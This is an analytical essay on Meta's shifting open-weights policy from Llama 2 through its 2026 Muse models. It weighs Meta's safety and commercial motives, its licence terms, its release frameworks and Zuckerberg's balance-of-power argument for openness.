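In March 2025, TechCrunch's *Meta has revenue sharing agreements with Llama AI model hosts, filing reveals* (2025) quoted a newly unredacted filing from a lawsuit that authors had brought against Meta. According to the filing, Meta "shares a percentage of the revenue" that hosting companies earn from Llama's users. The filing did not name the companies. TechCrunch contrasted this arrangement with Zuckerberg's July 2024 statement that "selling access" to Llama was not Meta's business model.

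But Zuckerberg had told investors about these deals eight days after Llama 2's release. TechCrunch included his remark about Microsoft, Amazon and Google in its report and dated it to the previous April, but the same words are in the transcript of the July 2023 call. The filing showed that Meta had carried out a plan it had already announced.

Zuckerberg's two statements are only just compatible. Meta let people download Llama for free and, unlike OpenAI with GPT-4, did not charge them to use it. But when a large company charged people to use Llama, Meta took a share of the revenue. A customer who rented Llama from one of those companies might reasonably have felt that the company was selling access and giving Meta part of the money.

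Nobody outside the deals knows how much they are worth. The title of the OECD's *Court filing reveals Meta profits from Llama AI amidst copyright lawsuit* (2025) goes beyond the evidence, because a share of revenue is a profit only if it exceeds the cost of developing the model. In its *Order on Sealing Requests* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California let Meta keep its partners' names secret, but not its estimates of revenue from generative AI.

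Meta expected $2 billion to $3 billion from generative AI in 2025, and between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years. In one passage of his June 2025 ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria attributed the ten-year figure to Llama, but elsewhere he described it as Meta's total revenue from generative AI. The figure is therefore evidence of how much Meta hoped to earn from generative AI as a whole, not of what it expected hosting companies to pay.

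Chhabria concluded that Meta had ultimately developed Llama for commercial reasons, even though the licence was free. Meta did not really dispute this. In the *Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), the authors' lawyers quote Meta's statement that it "hopes one day to recoup its significant investment", call this an understatement, and reply that Meta is not a charity.

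### What Meta's motives show

Meta's self-interest does not refute its arguments. Whether outsiders find faults in open models does not depend on whether Meta benefits. OpenAI had a commercial reason for secrecy too, so dismissing arguments because of their motives would mean dismissing both companies' arguments. A commercial motive can even be reassuring, because a company that profits from releasing models has a reason to continue, while one that releases them out of generosity may stop when money is short. TechCrunch reported that Zuckerberg was still calling openness "good business for us" in late 2024.

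A company's motives matter more when people have to take its word. When Clegg played down the dangers that Meta's own tests had found, he was speaking for a company that expected to gain from the release. He may well have been right, but outsiders could not check his claim before the model came out.

Meta's interests also helped predict what it might do later. Zuckerberg told investors in July 2023 that it was "a lot easier" for Meta to share its models because it was not selling access to them. If Meta started selling access, a free copy would compete with its own product. A model good enough to set Meta's apps apart might count as part of the "unique value" he wanted to keep private. And if other companies gave away equally good models, Meta could have cheap AI without paying to train it.

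Zuckerberg also gave a safety reason for stopping. In the same answer, quoted by MBI Deep Dives, he said Meta had deliberately not promised to open everything because a future model might cross "some kind of critical threshold". More capable models are likely to be both more dangerous and more valuable, so Meta could easily have safety and business reasons for keeping the same model closed. If Meta then said it was withholding its best model for safety, outsiders would have trouble telling whether that was the real reason. They could have judged this more easily if Meta had published the threshold in advance.

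## Has Meta kept to its own case since 2023?

Meta has kept the condition it attached to openness in 2023, but its main argument for openness has changed. It still publishes some strong models and keeps its best one closed, which Zuckerberg had always said might happen. He now defends openness mainly by arguing that widely shared AI lets people keep one another in check, an argument that applies most strongly to the model whose weights Meta has withheld.

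### 2024: Meta publishes its best model

In July 2024 Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters and came close to the best closed models of the time. In an accompanying letter, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", Zuckerberg compared Llama to Linux, which began well behind commercial versions of the Unix operating system and later overtook them. He expected Llama models to lead the industry from the following year.

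He repeated all three arguments from 2023 and added another about safety. If everyone has models of a similar generation, he wrote, governments and large institutions can hold bad actors in check, because they have more computing power to run those models. LeCun had told TIME something similar a few months earlier, imagining good AI defeating bad AI.

Zuckerberg still did not promise to publish everything. In April 2024 he told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would stop if a model's abilities changed in kind and releasing it seemed irresponsible. He also said that publishing a model would be a harder economic decision if the model itself became the product, because Meta would be commoditising its own business. He did not think Meta was in that position yet.

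In February 2025, Meta published its Frontier AI Framework, which made the safety limit far more specific than "today's models". Meta said it would not release a model that gave significant help towards a catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon, unless it could first reduce the risk to a moderate level. However, Meta itself would test the models and judge the risk.

### 2025: a more cautious letter, and LeCun leaves

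Llama 4 disappointed many developers when it came out in April 2025. Meta published two versions and announced a much larger one, Behemoth, but never published it. Zuckerberg then rebuilt the company's AI work around Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data-labelling company Scale AI and a signatory of the 2023 Statement of Support. Meta paid $14 billion for a stake in Scale AI, largely to recruit him, according to *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026). Wang became chief AI officer and head of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

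On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg published the letter "Personal Superintelligence". He wanted to share the benefits of superintelligence as widely as possible, but wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. He also told investors the same day that some models were becoming so large that few outsiders could run them, and he wondered whether publishing those would mainly help competitors. He said his thinking had not really changed, since Meta had never published everything.

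The remark about competitors was a change of emphasis, though. In 2023 Zuckerberg told investors that Meta gained when the rest of the industry adopted its tools.

LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving to start a company and continue his research into AI that learns how the physical world works. He did not present his departure as a protest about openness, but Meta lost the executive who thought closed models were a greater danger than open ones. Clegg had left earlier in the year, so Zuckerberg was the only one of the three still at the company.

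### Why was the first Muse Spark closed?

Meta released nothing comparable for a year after Llama 4. In April 2026 it introduced Muse Spark, the new unit's first model, and kept the weights private. *Life After Llama*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, called this a pivot away from the Llama strategy. Muse Spark did well on some tests of health questions and image understanding, but fell short in programming and long unsupervised tasks. Constantin reports that, by Meta's own figures, it ranked fourth on one general index, with 52 points against 57 for the leaders.

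Meta was therefore withholding a model, Muse Spark, that was not the best available. In 2023 Clegg had reassured people about Llama 2 by saying it was not a frontier model. But a model can trail its rivals and still be far more capable than Llama 2 was, so we cannot judge from Muse Spark's ranking whether it was safe to publish.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over the model. Meta found the remaining risk acceptable for Muse Spark's "deployment within Meta AI", its own assistant, but that judgement does not cover copies of the model that others control.

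PulseAugur's *Meta releases Muse Spark LLM after safety and risk assessment*, a machine-written summary of the report, adds that early tests found high chemical and biological risk, which Meta then reduced with several layers of safeguards. A second summary on the same site gives this risk as Meta's reason for keeping the model closed. These summaries are weak evidence of what Meta decided and why, but the reasoning would be sound, since anyone with the weights could remove the safeguards.

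### The return to openness in August 2026

On 10 August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters that it had distilled from Muse Spark to run on consumer hardware. In *The Future is for Everyone*, published the same day, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon". Meta also planned to open Muse Spark 1.2, a much larger model, according to Fortune (2026).

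*Muse Glimmer 30B*, Meta's description of Glimmer, rates Glimmer's chemical and biological risk as moderate at most, the level the 2025 framework allowed. Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence doesn't limit the size of a user's business or ban particular uses.

Analysts mostly gave commercial reasons for the release. Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* argues that Meta lost almost no revenue by giving away a good 30-billion-parameter model, because it would never have sold much access to a model that size in competition with Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Mistral. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* judged that Meta had "read the room", because the cost of running AI had risen sharply and companies wanted more control over their models.

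Zuckerberg also had investors to satisfy. *Meta开源最强AI模型，扎克伯格向OpenAI和Anthropic发起挑战*, an article by 鲍 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that Meta expected to spend up to $145 billion on capital projects in 2026 and that its shares had fallen by about 10 per cent that year. It quotes Neil Shah of the research firm Counterpoint, who thought that most of Meta's American rivals had left a gap in the market by keeping their models closed.

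Meta could return to openness in August without giving up much, and it faced a harder decision with its next flagship model. The release may still have been sincere.

### October: one model closed, another opened

Meta released that flagship, Muse Wonder, on 12 October. Wang said it matched ChatGPT and Claude in coding and in financial and legal work. Meta published no test results with it, but Lambert places it behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on standard tests, and about level with the best models from OpenAI and Google. Meta has kept the model's weights private. In 2023 neither Zuckerberg nor Clegg had said what Meta should do with a model that equalled its rivals' best but fell short of superintelligence.

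Three days later, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open. The model has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion of them for each token, so it needs much less computation than its size suggests. The whole model still has to fit in memory. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers can hold it together.

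Muse Spark Open was not Meta's second-best model either. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the company had released Muse Spark 1.3 in September without saying whether it would open the model. Lambert thinks Muse Spark Open is the older version 1.2 with extra safety training. Some observers suspected this training had damaged the model, but Lambert puts the loss at only one point on a general index of ability.

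| Release | Model | Weights | Meta's strongest finished model at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Open | Yes |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Open | Yes |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed | Yes |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Open | No |
| September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed | Yes |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Closed | Yes |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Open | No |

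Describing the new policy, Wang told Bloomberg that "because of both safety and capabilities", Meta "will generally not open-source our most powerful models" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*). He added that it was important to keep opening good models over time, and that Meta intended to.

"Capabilities" is ambiguous here. Wang may have meant dangerous abilities, in which case he gave one reason twice, or he may have meant that the best abilities are worth keeping from competitors. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, paraphrases the two reasons as security and performance, which is closer to the second meaning.

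Constantin pointed out that Zuckerberg had said "close to the opposite" five weeks earlier, when he told the Sources podcast that it was "quite dangerous" for rivals to train more advanced models and not release them. The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because a company can release a model without publishing its weights. Zuckerberg was complaining about models that nobody outside a laboratory can use, whereas developers can pay to use Muse Wonder, which also powers the paid version of Meta's personal assistant. But OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to strong models too, so if paid access counts as release, Meta can hardly cite Muse Wonder as evidence that it is more open than they are.

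### What Meta disclosed about the danger of Muse Spark Open

Meta said it had tested Muse Spark Open for the most severe risks and that the model met the release thresholds in the company's current safety framework. The announcement contains no separate finding on chemical or biological weapons. Meta referred readers to the model card for detailed results and said a full evaluation report would be "available soon".

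Meta cannot recall the weights, so it would have made better use of outside scrutiny by publishing the full report a few weeks before releasing them.

The extra safety training was meant to make the model harder to misuse when it runs without the filters that surround a commercial service. Meta also recommends, in a passage of the model card that Lambert quotes, that developers add their own safeguards, but an attacker would leave these out. The announcement does not mention removing dangerous material from the original training data, the more tamper-resistant protection that Tse and colleagues described.

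### The terms of the Muse licence

Meta released Muse Spark Open under its own Muse Model License, whose "limited commercial terms" let many developers use the model for free. According to Lambert's summary, a company that deploys the model needs a separate agreement with Meta if its whole business makes more than $20 million a month. Products must display "Built with Muse", and users must follow an acceptable use policy. The licence permits internal research and internal applications.

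The revenue limit affects many more companies than Llama 2's limit of 700 million monthly users, which applied to only a few very large companies. An insurer with revenue of $300 million a year, or $25 million a month, could apparently use Muse Spark Open to help its staff sort letters, but would need Meta's agreement before building the model into a service for its customers. The Llama 2 licence would not have required the insurer to get that agreement.

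Lambert writes that these terms also apply to the model's outputs, which leaves it unclear whether developers can safely use those outputs to train other models. Meta's conditions on learning from its own model are hard to reconcile with what Zuckerberg had written in August, when he argued against American limits on learning from other companies' models. Chan (2026), in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, reported that he defended distillation and said it was important to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe".

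Lambert expects many people to ignore the more complicated terms, and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations. But he calls the licence an unnecessary strategic risk for a company trying to win developers back. Other developers of open models use similar revenue limits to get a share of what hosting companies earn, and Meta had made such deals for Llama.

European law may have given Meta another reason to open one model and close the other. Constantin notes that the European Union's AI Act exempts free and open models from some paperwork, unless they pose "systemic risk". This exemption would explain Meta's decision on Muse Glimmer better than its decision on Muse Spark Open, whose licence may not count as free because it makes larger companies seek a separate agreement.

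### What became of the three arguments

Zuckerberg still makes the scrutiny argument, but in a reduced form. He writes that open-source systems are more secure because more people can find their weaknesses, but he also expects scrutiny to come from people using Meta's products. He argues that if billions of people use and scrutinise personal AI agents, developers will have solved the problem of making those agents serve their users' interests.

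Ordinary use reveals some faults, such as an assistant that keeps booking the wrong flights, but it is much less likely to reveal a rare dangerous ability or a bias that users share. Many people can also be satisfied with a model that harms others. In 2023, Meta promised scrutiny from researchers who could inspect the model's internals.

Zuckerberg kept the argument about innovation and broadened it. He predicts that superintelligence will let ordinary people invent things, start businesses and contribute to science. Most of this depends on cheap access to a good model, which a closed service could provide. Open weights matter more in his remarks about developers, where he says models learning from other models is central to how open-source AI works.

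The argument about control has grown the most. Meta left it out of its launch announcement in 2023. Three years later Zuckerberg based a philosophy on it, and warned against leaving superintelligence to a few people, companies or governments, or to "AI itself". He wrote that most other laboratories build AI mainly for companies and governments, so if they lead, institutions will gain power at the expense of individuals. LeCun had warned most forcefully about the same concentration of power in 2023, and his view became Meta's official position after he left.

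LeCun's argument about national advantage also became more prominent. Zuckerberg wants American open models to be the best in the world and asked Washington to ease the limits on training data that he says hold them back. He opposed restricting foreign open models, arguing that this would leave people with worse AI and centralise it further. Wang expects developers in China to build on Muse Spark Open, according to Kitson, and would welcome that as a way to spread its principles.

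Meta has also changed the limits it set on its case in 2023. It defended openness then for "today's AI models", and Clegg said governments should decide whether to open superintelligent ones. Zuckerberg now applies his argument to superintelligence. He offers the American government unfinished versions of new models so it can prepare its defences, but warns that delaying American releases by even a month could give foreign rivals the lead.

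Meta's board, not a government, now has the power to approve the company's safety criteria for releases and to review whether each model meets them. Zuckerberg wrote that nobody, including himself, should make such decisions alone. This is an improvement on 2023, when Meta named no criteria and no one to apply them. But the board is a weak check on Zuckerberg, because he controls most of the votes that elect it.

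### Does a balance of power make AI safe?

Zuckerberg explains his main safety argument with a thought experiment. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today. He reasons the same way about computer security. One person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use them to find and fix the holes in their own systems.

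The courtroom is a favourable example because each side can hear and answer the other's case before anything happens, and a judge enforces the rules. Computer security is less orderly. Defenders can use the same tools as attackers, as Hugging Face did in July 2026, but they must protect every system and install every patch, while an attacker needs only one vulnerability.

The argument is weakest for biological weapons, because a victim's own AI does not stop an infection. Zuckerberg treats this danger separately and with less confidence. He says people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so, perhaps because it is less profitable than cyberattacks. He wants governments to control dangerous materials and approve new treatments faster, and says Meta should adjust its strategy if examples of harm appear.

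That last policy can work for a closed model but comes too late once the weights are published. This is a reason to doubt that the balance-of-power argument justifies publishing a model whose biological abilities are uncertain.

Zuckerberg writes that the defenders who keep bad actors in check must always have more power, as police and armies do today, so his argument does not rely on everyone having equal power. He expects defenders to have more computing power and, in some cases, better models. They can have better models only if somebody keeps those models from everyone else. His essay therefore supports holding some models back, even though he calls it the "most dangerous scenario" when laboratories train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

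When Zuckerberg talks about distributing superintelligence, he mostly means offering billions of people free or cheap agents that run on Meta's computers. A tenant with such an agent might negotiate better with a landlord, but would gain no power over Meta, which could change or withdraw the agent. He promises a private mode and agents that follow their users' values instead of the company's. Publishing the weights would protect users from Meta more directly, because they could keep a copy whatever Meta did next.

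### Safety, business or both?

Meta's defenders can say that the company always made openness conditional and has now applied the condition, and the record supports them on the main point. Zuckerberg stated the condition to Fridman and to investors in 2023, when Meta still had strong business reasons to publish, so he did not invent it to excuse Muse Wonder. Meta later wrote down criteria and gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before releasing it.

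This reading fits Muse Spark less well. If the model was too dangerous to publish in April 2026, Meta needs to explain why a later version was safe enough in October. It could point to the extra training, but users can undo that. It could also point out that Chinese companies had released stronger open models by then, so publishing Muse Spark Open added little danger. That would be reasonable, but it would mean the decision depended on competitors' releases as well as on what the model could do.

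Commercial motives explain the timing more easily. Meta published its best models when it was not selling access to them and was trying to establish Llama as a standard. Fortune observes that Llama gave Meta influence while its rivals took more of the revenue. Meta now sells developers access to its models, so free copies of the best one would compete with a paid product.

Zuckerberg predicted in 2024 that openness would become a harder decision if the model became the product. Cheeky Pint's *Muse Wonder* (2026), an October podcast interview with him and Wang, has a section headed "Why the model is the product". In the interview, he recalled committing $100 billion or $200 billion before he had seen the new models. A company with that much to recover has an obvious reason to charge for the models. 财经网's *Meta发布开源AI模型，核心尖端技术仍保持闭源* (2026), a Chinese news report, presents the release of Muse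 Spark Open as a step towards turning Meta's AI spending into revenue.

The licences are the clearest evidence of commercial motives. Meta gave its most permissive licence to Muse Glimmer, the model it had least hope of selling, and put a revenue limit on the more valuable Muse Spark Open. Safety cannot explain that limit, since a small company can misuse a model as badly as a large one. But the licence shows only how Meta wanted to profit from a model it had already decided to publish, not why it kept Muse Wonder closed.

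Both motives probably played a part, as Zuckerberg suggested in July 2025 when he mentioned competitors and safety on the same day. Muse Wonder is Meta's most valuable model and probably its most dangerous, so keeping it closed serves both purposes, and we can't tell from that decision which mattered more. A better test would be whether Meta also keeps closed a model with great commercial value and little capacity for harm, because safety would not be the reason for that.
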